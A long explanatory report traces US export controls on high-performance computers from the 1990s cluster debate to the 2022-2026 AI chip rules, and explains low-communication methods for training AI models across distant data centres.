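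The change also ended the advance notice that exporters had to give the government of some shipments below the licensing threshold, because from 20 March 2001 the notification and licensing thresholds were the same. Exporters had submitted 3,764 complete notices between February 1998 and September 2000. The Commerce Department asked for licence applications in 204 of these cases. It approved 39 with conditions, denied 12 and returned 153 without approval, some over concerns about the buyer and others because information was missing.

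Commerce and Defense officials thought the small number of refusals showed that the notices had been of little use. GAO replied that nobody could judge the importance of the 165 unapproved sales without a security assessment. The administration also wanted to end the annual report on computer exports to Tier 3, a report that might have helped officials notice patterns in a buyer's purchases. But neither the notices nor the report would have revealed a typical cluster, because personal computers were rated below the reporting levels.

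### How far a cluster could replace a large machine

In his prepared statement, Thompson predicted that GAO would contradict the claim that clustering had made the controls ineffective. Westin instead repeated GAO's December 2000 finding that clustering had made them ineffective. The disagreement narrowed when Thompson asked whether a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS, the level builders had already reached, was equivalent to a single computer with that rating. Westin replied that not all applications would run the same on both.

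Thompson then asked whether 70,000 was the ceiling for clusters. Phillips said it applied only to clusters of mass-market parts. Builders had gone higher, sometimes considerably, with components restricted by export controls or by their manufacturers. He accepted that a country able to buy more powerful computers might also build more powerful clusters from them. The new threshold could therefore raise the ceiling, since a Tier 3 buyer could now import machines of up to 85,000 MTOPS without a licence and link them.

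Phillips also confirmed that the government was easing export controls on single machines rated above the level that clusters of mass-market parts had reached. GAO estimated that Tier 3 buyers could obtain American computers of 85,000 MTOPS almost a year before they could assemble clusters with a comparable rating. Single machines could keep their advantage longer for programs that exchange data constantly.

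Phillips told the hearing that a commander directing forces needs results immediately, while researchers can wait longer for a cluster to finish. He added that most high performance computers had traditionally been used for research. His testimony supported Thompson's point about the battlefield but weakened Thompson's wider case, because in much weapons research, relying on a cluster might slow the work without stopping it.

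Even battlefield computing did not always require a large machine. McLoughlin and Fergusson, drawing on the CSIS commission's report, explain that a mainframe is better for collecting data from many sources at once, but clusters can do some of the computing needed to develop battlefield software. Ordinary laptops could then run the finished programs in the field.

Some evidence of substitution came from the United States. Phillips told the senators that the Defense Department was moving from specialised machines by companies such as Cray and Silicon Graphics to linked groups of smaller commercial systems. *WSJ article about clusters & nuclear proliferation* (Bohn, 1998) relayed a Wall Street Journal account of a cluster that an undergraduate had assembled in two months. On several important applications, it was about as fast as an IBM SP2, the type of computer that had been diverted to Russia.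 A Silicon Graphics machine at the same institution cost nearly five times as much as the cluster. This is a comparison of the kind of replacement the senators were debating, although it covers only some programs and the cluster's users had expert colleagues nearby.

### The case for ending hardware controls

Senator Robert Bennett, a Republican from Utah, argued that other countries, including China, made chips as powerful as some that the United States had tried to control. He said that American companies would lose sales in harmless markets because of the restrictions, and that foreign manufacturers would grow as a result.

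Bennett also imagined Saddam Hussein getting the power of a supercomputer without importing any computers, by using a service like the one Juno Online Services was considering. Juno, an internet provider, had announced in February that it might run calculations on its free subscribers' idle computers. It suggested that the computers' combined speed might approach a petahertz, equivalent to two million processors running at 500 MHz.

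Juno's figure is a sum of clock speeds and doesn't account for the slow connections between people's homes. Such a network could search for a cipher key, but it could not run a fine-grained weapons simulation at anything like its combined speed. Bennett used the example to support GAO's call for a study, which he wanted to continue indefinitely because any single report would soon be out of date. Westin answered that there might be no good way to control computer exports, so the government also needed to plan countermeasures.

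In a report presented to Congress on 8 June 2001, the CSIS commission recommended ending all export controls on computer hardware, according to Washington Technology. It argued that powerful computers are not essential for building weapons, an argument that did not depend on the existence of clusters. It also rejected MTOPS as a static measure that could not deal with clusters or with computers connected over the internet, and doubted that any other single measure could describe a system's performance.

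Thompson and Senator John Warner dissented in a letter that the commission printed with its report. They agreed that the American military should adopt information technology faster, but warned that ending hardware controls might allow adversaries "to match our capabilities". Warner had requested the audit that found the existing controls ineffective. Like GAO, the two senators took that finding as a reason to look for better controls, whereas the commission wanted to stop controlling hardware.

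The industry group CCRE, by then an alliance of 16 companies and trade associations, sided with the commission and supported ending performance limits on commercial computers and chips. Its members stood to gain, but perhaps not much in the short term. Reinsch estimated that Tier 3 accounted for 5 to 10% of sales, although it included the fast-growing markets of China and India. Thompson used this small share to argue that the controls did little commercial harm. He also noted that the government approved over 90% of licence applications above the threshold, which suggests that the controls blocked few sales.

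The claim that foreign suppliers would replace American ones was weak for large integrated computers. Japan, the main competitor, had agreed to tell the United States about such sales to Tier 3 countries, and the State Department told GAO that it had received no reports for several years, perhaps five. A Tier 3 buyer whose program could not run on a cluster still had few other suppliers.

John Hamre, the president of CSIS, had opposed these exports as a defence official, but according to Bennett he came to fear that American manufacturers would fall behind and leave the military dependent on foreign suppliers. Phillips called this a legitimate concern, though he said American companies still had a strong position in the market.

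Thompson asked why, if nothing could be controlled, the United States did not also sell computers to Syria and Libya. He argued that controls could be worthwhile even if they only delayed a country's progress. This is a fair defence of an imperfect control, but it depends on how long the delay lasts, and the only estimate anyone at the hearing had for clusters was the Defense Department's projection for the end of the year.

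The new Bush administration began by reviewing the policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The administration raised the threshold again in 2002, but Congress kept the requirement to have one. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions.

### Clusters in India, China and Iran

A cluster in a restricted country replaced a controlled computer only if it ran work that would otherwise have needed such a computer, and ran it well enough to be useful. Published descriptions of the best-known clusters rarely give enough detail to tell whether those clusters did.

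GAO's December 2000 report included a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India. GAO described the machine as a system of readily available components but did not give its speed or say what anyone used it for, so the photograph shows only that the centre had a cluster.

GAO also mentioned an unnamed Indian facility that advertised clusters of workstations joined by commercially available interconnects. The Commerce Department had placed it on the Entities List, a public list of foreign organisations that might divert purchases to weapons of mass destruction or missiles. American companies needed a licence to sell to the facility, so it had a clear reason to build a cluster. GAO did not report how fast the clusters were or whether they had been used for weapons work.

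Bohn's message mentions a third Indian cluster. The president of Myricom, the American company that made the high-speed Myrinet network, told the Wall Street Journal that he had been upset when India announced a cluster without mentioning his firm, but was glad of the omission after India's nuclear test. His remark implies that the builders had obtained Myrinet, but it does not connect the cluster with the test.

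More is known about some later machines:

| Cluster | Parts | Performance | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM Padma, India, 2003 | 248 IBM Power4 processors and an Indian-designed network | Peak of about 1 teraflop, 0.53 on Linpack | Scientific computing |
| Dawning 4000A, China, 2004 | 2,560 AMD Opteron processors and a Myrinet network | Peak of about 11.3 teraflops, 8.1 on Linpack | Public computing centre in Shanghai |
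| Amirkabir University, Iran, 2007 | 216 AMD Opteron processor cores running Linux | Announced peak of about 0.86 teraflops | Weather research |

India's government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988, after the country had difficulty buying American supercomputers. C-DAC built PARAM Padma and its other machines to do scientific work for which India could not rely on imports. They were substitutes in that sense, but they do not show that India could replace every restricted machine. PARAM Padma depended on imported processors, but its designers made their own network, so American controls on switches would not have stopped them.

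A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox found that users in China were already combining smaller imported computers by 1999, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's summary. Thompson quoted the committee's judgement that such workarounds were "difficult and imperfect". Chinese buyers also still wanted finished machines. Licence-free American exports to China of computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS rose from 23 in 1996 to 123 in 1997. These figures do not show that clusters could not do the work, because buyers may have had many reasons to avoid the labour of running one.

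By 2004 the case for substitution was much stronger. The Dawning 4000A ranked tenth on that June's TOP500 list and achieved about 72% of its peak on Linpack, compared with 33% for Avalon in 1998. A Chinese centre could thus get high delivered performance from commercial processors and a commercial network, at least on a program that suits clusters. The machine's public role was civilian, and its Linpack result is weak evidence of how well it would have run a submarine model or a nuclear weapons simulation.

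Under an almost complete embargo, Iranian engineers could not lawfully import even the ordinary American computers that India and China could buy freely. Press reports in December 2007 described a cluster with AMD processors at Amirkabir University in Tehran. AMD said it had not authorised any shipments to Iran. The parts were common enough to reach the country anyway, which supports the argument that such hardware was hard to control. The builders announced a theoretical peak and a civilian use, but these do not show how the cluster performed on weather models. No military use is publicly known.

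These machines support Bennett's claim that restricted countries could acquire large amounts of computing power. Thompson's objection could still hold, because none of the published accounts shows a cluster replacing a controlled computer in a demanding military program.

### Would Beowulf software need a licence?

Cluster builders also worried about export controls. In June 1998 a rumour spread on the Beowulf mailing list that the government might restrict Beowulf technology, as Bohn recalled six months later. The issue came up again in January 2001, when the administration said it would put more emphasis on controlling software.

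The officials at the January briefing meant software for military applications, such as programs that calculate how an aircraft reflects radar. DeLeon said these programs took a long time to write and often relied on classified data. The government already controlled them, and Podesta said it did not intend to widen the definition. Instead, the Defense Department would fund technology to prevent adversaries from using or reverse-engineering the programs, and agencies would spend six months making companies and officials more aware of the existing rules.

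A reporter asked why software, which could cross borders unnoticed, would be easier to control than crates of computers. DeLeon replied that software and skilled users made the hardware valuable for military work, which explained why the programs were worth protecting but not why they would be easier to control. Podesta gave a better answer: these were large, specialised programs that nobody could buy in a shop or download.

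The day after the announcement, the cluster specialist Greg Lindahl discussed the *Fact Sheet on Export Controls on High Performance Computers* on the Beowulf mailing list. He noted that the government had not added any new classes of software to the controls. Scyld Beowulf, a package for building clusters, therefore remained uncontrolled, although Iraq could use it to build a machine that exceeded the threshold. Lindahl thought wider software controls would probably fail too, because building a medium-sized cluster took so little effort. Another subscriber suggested that the open-source community regulate itself, but admitted that this went against the idea of open source.

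### The rule of 2006

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gave the continued growth of commodity clusters as one reason for replacing MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The new formula was directed at high-end proprietary systems, especially vector computers, whose processors were weighted three times as heavily as others. The bureau set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, partly because Chinese commodity clusters had already reached the TOP500 list.

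## US controls on AI chips since 2022: from link speed to performance density

The 2006 limit, like the MTOPS limits before it, applied to whole computers. Other export rules already covered some individual chips, and in October 2022 the United States added controls on processors for artificial intelligence (AI). To train a large AI model, developers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of these chips, which exchange intermediate results at every step.

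### Two tests for one chip

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS said it would refuse most applications by default. Computers containing such a chip also needed a licence.

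An exporter calculated the score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handled. A chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scored 4,800, as did one that performed 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a chip worked at several bit lengths, the highest score counted. Like an MTOPS rating, the score was a theoretical peak, calculated as if every part of the chip were working at once. Exporters had to use the highest speed the maker claimed in a manual or brochure.

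The link test added up the speeds in both directions of all the chip's connections, except those to its working memory. It also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the controlled speed, so a maker could not comply by using a software setting to limit the speed if the customer could undo it. The rules had used link speed in the 1990s to discount additional processors and to define controlled interconnect equipment, and in 2022 it helped decide whether a chip needed a licence.

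### The A800 and H800

Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips, made two products for China that exceeded the processing limit but stayed below the link limit. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to the company's specifications, which gives it a score of 4,992. It can exchange 600 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, and another 64 over a standard connection to the rest of the computer. One of the two products for China, the A800, was an A100 with NVLink reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. This lowered its total to 464 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence under the chip rule.

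The H800 was a version of the newer H100. It scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but its links carried only 528 gigabytes per second. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developing such chips was legal and that Nvidia had designed them around the link-speed limit.

Slower links reduced the chips' value for training less than the specifications might suggest. Suppose A100s spend 80% of each training step computing and 20% exchanging data. With A800s, the exchange takes one and a half times as long, so the step takes 10% longer. Replacing H100s, whose NVLink runs at 900 gigabytes per second, with H800s makes the step 25% longer under the same assumptions. Programmers can avoid part of this delay by having the chips compute while data is in transit, and buyers can make up for the rest by using more chips. Even the reduced NVLink carried tens of thousands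 of times as much data per second as Avalon's Fast Ethernet.

### A supercomputer defined by volume

The 2022 rule also defined a supercomputer, and this definition did add up the performance of separate processors. A system qualified if its combined theoretical peak was at least 100 petaflops (a petaflops is a million gigaflops) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS explained that this volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor covered with racks 6.5 feet high, which is room for 400 racks. The volume could include the empty space between racks and extend over adjoining floors.

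An exporter needed a licence for a listed chip or computer if it knew the item would go into such a machine in China, even if the item was below the limits for a single chip. For example, the A800 did not need a licence under the chip rule, but it had a 64-bit peak of 19.5 teraflops, so about 5,100 of them in one hall would have made a supercomputer.

BIS noted that supercomputers typically have thousands of closely coupled processor cores, but its definition sets no minimum link speed. The volume limit probably serves as a rough substitute, since machines that are far apart are harder to couple tightly. Because of this limit, two halls that are each below 100 petaflops are outside the definition if they are far enough apart, however well they are connected.

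The control depended on what the exporter knew, as the 1996 rule on upgrades had. BIS expected 1,600 additional licence applications a year from the chip controls and five from the section of the regulations that covered supercomputers and chip factories.

BIS justified the supercomputer control with a military reason that had been missing from the 2001 debate. According to an earlier notice quoted in the rule, China's National University of Defense Technology had used American multicore processors, circuit boards and co-processors to build the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers. The US government believed that both were used in nuclear weapons work. These machines are stronger evidence of substitution than any of the earlier clusters, but the university designed their interconnects itself, so they were not commodity clusters.

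### From link speed to density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed link speed from the chip test. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips not covered by the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS kept the processing score, renamed it total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure, performance density, which Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) describes as TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

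BIS wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together equal a restricted one, a concern similar to those in the cluster debate. A limit on TPP alone would not have prevented this, because a chipmaker could divide a large design into several smaller chips, each below the limit. Dividing a chip reduces its TPP and area in the same proportion, so its performance density stays the same.

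The A800 illustrates the calculation. The chip has an area of 826 square millimetres:

TPP = 624 × 8 = 4,992

performance density = 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.04

The A800 now needed a licence because its TPP was above 4,800. Half an A800 would have a TPP of only 2,496 but the same density, 6.04. It would still need a licence, because the new rule also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A quarter of an A800, with a TPP of 1,248, would not need one. Four of these would match the original's peak performance, so the density test only narrowed the loophole.

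The rule had two levels of control for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

An exporter who gave notice had to wait up to 25 days for the government to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

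Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a chip of about 814 square millimetres. Its TPP is therefore 2,368 and its density about 2.9, just outside both ranges that required notice. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. But BIS no longer tested link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 gigabytes per second as the H100. That is more than twice the speed of the H800's NVLink, so Chinese buyers could now get a chip that was weaker than the H800 but easier to combine.

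The density test still made aggregation more expensive. A low-density chip uses more silicon for the same performance, and a buyer who needs seven chips instead of one also needs more servers, power and switches. The 2022 rule had instead tried to limit the speed of the links between chips. In April 2025 the government partly returned to that approach. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two.

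Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chip controls assume someone can stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, diverting stronger ones through third countries or renting them remotely. The controls provide no way to do this. The objection applies to the H20 as much as to the PCs of the 1990s, because officials cannot tell from a per-chip export limit how many chips a buyer already has.

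### The country caps of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration adopted a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that would have counted all the chips a country received. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists reducing the risks from the uncontrolled spread of the largest clusters as one of the rule's aims. The rule gave most countries an allocation of total processing performance (TPP). Each licensed export used up part of that allocation, and BIS published a table of the running totals.

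According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), countries that were not close allies could each buy up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States could double its cap. If an advanced chip means an H100, the 50,000-chip cap was about 790 million TPP.

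Because the caps counted total TPP, buyers could not get more computing power by replacing a large chip with several smaller ones. Seven H20s used slightly more of the allocation than one H100. The rule also did not need to distinguish fast links from slow ones. It would have counted 50,000 chips in 50,000 separate offices the same as 50,000 chips in one cluster. This would have overestimated the scattered chips' combined power, just as applying the MTOPS formula to office networks would have overestimated theirs. The error mattered less here because few people buy data-centre chips for ordinary office work.

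Large operators could apply for their own allocations. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds. Approved companies from close allies could place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country outside that group. Approved companies from most other countries could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Once a company was approved, BIS no longer counted its chips against the host country's allocation.

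Small orders were exempt from licensing, so they would not have appeared in BIS's total of licensed chips. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) gives the exemption's limit as 26.9 million TPP a year for each final recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Thirty recipients in one country, each buying the maximum, could together have received about as many chips as the country's whole cap allowed. BIS would have needed to find out whether the thirty were really one buyer.

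The caps were never tested in practice. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and several American allies had objected to the rule, which was not formally repealed until November 2026.

### The rules in late 2026

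Exporters still classify chips by TPP and performance density, but the US will now consider licensing much more powerful chips for export to China. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the level at which BIS had normally refused applications.

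Under the Federal Register text of the January rule, total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If a million H200s were shipped to US customers, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. The limit applies to each product's total shipments, so it does not restrict how many chips one Chinese buyer can put in a single cluster. The recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

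In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said it wanted controls on remote use to match those on physical shipments.

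Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the new limit, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A network connection between data centres can therefore be a reason to add them together, whereas under the MTOPS rules a network connection between computers was a reason not to.

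A customer could still try to stay below the limit by renting from several operators. Renting 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies would give it about 33 million TPP, with only about 11 million from each. If the customer connected the three sites to work on one job, the sites might meet the definition of linked data centres, even though the operators might not know about each other. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

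The rule took effect on 19 November. Operators that already supply such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considered the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

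Chinese companies can also combine chips of their own. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of the company's Ascend 910C processors, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 much stronger chips. The last row of the table comes from separate tests in 2025, one by Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow and the other by the developers of SGLang, a free program for running AI models. Both groups ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces.

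| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| Peak per processor, 16-bit (teraflops) | 780 | 2,500 |
| Peak of the system, 16-bit (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |
| Power per petaflops (kilowatts) | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Tokens generated per second per processor | 1,943 | 7,583 |

Each Huawei processor has less than a third of the peak performance of its Nvidia counterpart, but the Huawei system has more than five times as many processors, so its total peak is two-thirds higher. It also uses nearly four times as much electricity. A country with plenty of power and enough chips can accept that trade-off, much as Livermore's analysts had expected India and China to make up for the extra labour of running a cluster.

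If every processor generated text at the measured rate, the Huawei system would produce about 750,000 tokens per second and the Nvidia rack about 550,000. Huawei's advantage would shrink from 67% in peak performance to 37% in text generation, and the Nvidia rack would produce nearly three times as many tokens for the same electricity. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts and settings, and neither measured a whole system generating text. Neither group tested training speed.

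Like a Beowulf, the CloudMatrix 384 gets its performance from the number of its processors, but it connects them with a network Huawei designed rather than an ordinary one. The network uses thousands of optical transceivers and carries 392 gigabytes per second in each direction for every processor, about 30,000 times the speed of Avalon's Fast Ethernet. In Huawei's tests, communication between servers had almost the same bandwidth as communication within one, and added less than a microsecond of delay. Fine-grained programs that would have left a Beowulf's processors waiting for data can therefore use many of the CloudMatrix's processors at once.

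The old export rules would also have treated the two machines differently, since they excluded Ethernet clusters but not machines with proprietary high-performance networks. The Stanford study's principle that a network is only as controllable as its most controllable part also gives different results for the two machines. Nobody could control a Beowulf's parts, but the Ascend processors have to come from one of the few factories able to make advanced chips. American limits on exports of finished chips do not restrict a machine built from Huawei's own processors, so the United States has to restrict their manufacture. The November 2026 rule does some of this by giving chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show a foreign factory that an advanced chip is not a controlled data-centre processor.

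## AI training spread over many sites: what has been done and at what cost

Ordinary AI training needs fast links between chips because the chips exchange data frequently. Since 2023, researchers have developed training methods in which chips exchange data far less often, and several groups have used these methods to train language models on chips hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. They call training distributed when one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and decentralised when many contributors lend their computers without central coordination. They acknowledge that no project is yet fully decentralised.

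### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. At each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to improve the model's predictions. The most common way to divide this work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and make the same adjustment, so all copies stay identical.

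A gradient contains one number for every parameter. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, it takes up 20 gigabytes, and sending it over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If the chips compute each step in 20 seconds and exchange data after every one, they are idle for eight times as long as they compute. If they exchange data only once every 100 steps, they are idle for 160 seconds after every 2,000 seconds of computing, which makes training take 8% longer than the computing alone.

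Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that a common averaging method, which passes data around a ring of participants, moves about twice the size of the gradient over each link. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over home connections at 60 megabits per second, ordinary data parallelism would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Links between servers in an AI data centre carry tens of gigabytes per second. At 50 gigabytes per second, sending the 20-gigabyte gradient takes less than half a second.

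Large models also need more memory than one chip has. According to *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026), a common training set-up needs 16 bytes per parameter for the model, its gradients and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). A model with 535 billion parameters therefore needs almost 8 tebibytes, while Nvidia's B200 chip has 185 gibibytes. Developers must split such a model between chips, which exchange intermediate results during each training step and gradients at the end of it. Most low-communication methods keep the heavier traffic, the intermediate results, inside each site and reduce only the exchange between complete copies of the model.

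### Local SGD and DiLoCo

Local SGD, the simplest of these methods, takes its name from stochastic gradient descent, a standard way of adjusting parameters. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, adds a second optimiser. Both work in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on different text for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
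3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones to find the change it has made.
4. The sites average their changes.
5. They use the average to update the starting parameters, and begin the next round from the result.

If *M* sites start from parameters θ and site *m* ends with θₘ, the averaged change is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

Local SGD subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the average of the sites' parameters. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and four sites move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.88. Δ is the average decrease, 0.09, so the next round starts at 0.91. DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient and passes it to an outer optimiser, whose momentum adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the parameter, DiLoCo can move it below 0.91. Its developers found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

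When sites run 100 local steps in each round, they exchange a hundredth as much data as they would if they synchronized after every step. This turns a fine-grained program into a coarse-grained one without improving the network. The same approach would ruin a weather model, but AI training can tolerate some differences between the sites' copies of the model because many slightly different sets of parameters work well.

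The copies still drift apart between exchanges, which reduces performance. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo could run up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of performance, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a single site to produce an equally good model, though this extrapolates far beyond eight sites.

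### Smaller messages and shorter waits

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data but still sends it in bursts. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into pieces and exchanges them at different times. If the 20-gigabyte model in the example were divided into 100 equal pieces, the sites could exchange one 0.2-gigabyte piece at each step. This would take 1.6 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, and the chips could keep training during the exchange. A link of 80 megabits per second would be just fast enough to send one piece in each 20-second step.

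When communication overlaps with computation, each site trains for a few steps before it receives the others' changes. This has little effect on quality if the delay is short. All sites still have to advance in step, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lets sites reach approximate instead of exact agreement, partly while they continue computing. In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, this reduced waiting considerably, and training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's.

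Sites can also compress the changes they send. Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits, for instance 8 or 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both discard information, so many systems record what they left out and add it to a later message, a technique called error feedback.

SparseLoCo combines these methods with local steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each site sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits, at 32 bits per number, to 896, a factor of about 146. A full set of changes for a model of 72.7 billion parameters shrinks from 291 gigabytes to about 2.

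### Decoupled DiLoCo

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let each site train at its own speed. The sites, which they call learners, send pieces of the model to a central program, the syncer. The syncer needs updates from only a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one. If there is time, it waits briefly for others before combining the changes, and it gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. If a learner fails, the others carry on, and the failed learner can later rejoin with an up-to-date copy of the model.

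The researchers simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each breaking down once a year on average, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful training. With ordinary data parallelism, the figure was 58% when training could continue on fewer chips after a failure, and 27% when it could not. The training runs used only thousands of real chips, and the researchers reduced the batches to imitate the simulated failures.

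Splitting training among several learners hardly changed model quality. Without failures, a 5-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. The methods also performed similarly on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the same experiments, training a 2-billion-parameter model on about five times as much text raised its average by roughly six points. At that rate, losing a factor of 1.5 in computation, as estimated for the original DiLoCo with eight sites, might lower the score by one or two points. The observed gap of 0.3 points suggests a smaller loss, although random variation could account for it.

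The short wait for other learners was important. In an experiment with two types of chip running at different speeds, the average score on image tests was 37.6% when the syncer waited for every learner and 25.7% when it proceeded with whichever finished first. With the short wait, the score was 37.0% and all the chips stayed busy.

After the main run and further training, the decoupled model scored higher than the ordinary model on a mathematics test (35.4% against 23.8%) but lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6% against 21.4%).

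Google has also used the method between real sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In a separate simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Each learner can be a large cluster, so a company can use the method to combine data centres it already owns.

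### Public training runs over the internet

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit also used in legal thresholds on training. A common estimate of this total for language models is 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

#### INTELLECT-1

The start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. Training took an estimated 6 × 10²² FLOP. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of up to 14 servers, each with eight H100 chips, in up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia. Thirty contributors supplied the servers.

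The servers used DiLoCo with 100 local steps, which took about 38 minutes, and sent the changes as 8-bit numbers. Fewer exchanges reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and smaller numbers reduced it by another factor of four. The time needed for an exchange depended on distance:

| Location of the servers | Typical exchange (seconds) | Share of time spent computing | Share of peak performance used |
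|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 469 | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The last column shows the share of the chips' theoretical speed used for training. Even when the servers exchanged no data, they used less than half of it, so most of the gap between peak and delivered performance arose inside the servers. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3, which ran on about 16,000 H100s with fast links. By this measure, spreading the work over three continents reduced INTELLECT-1's efficiency only slightly.

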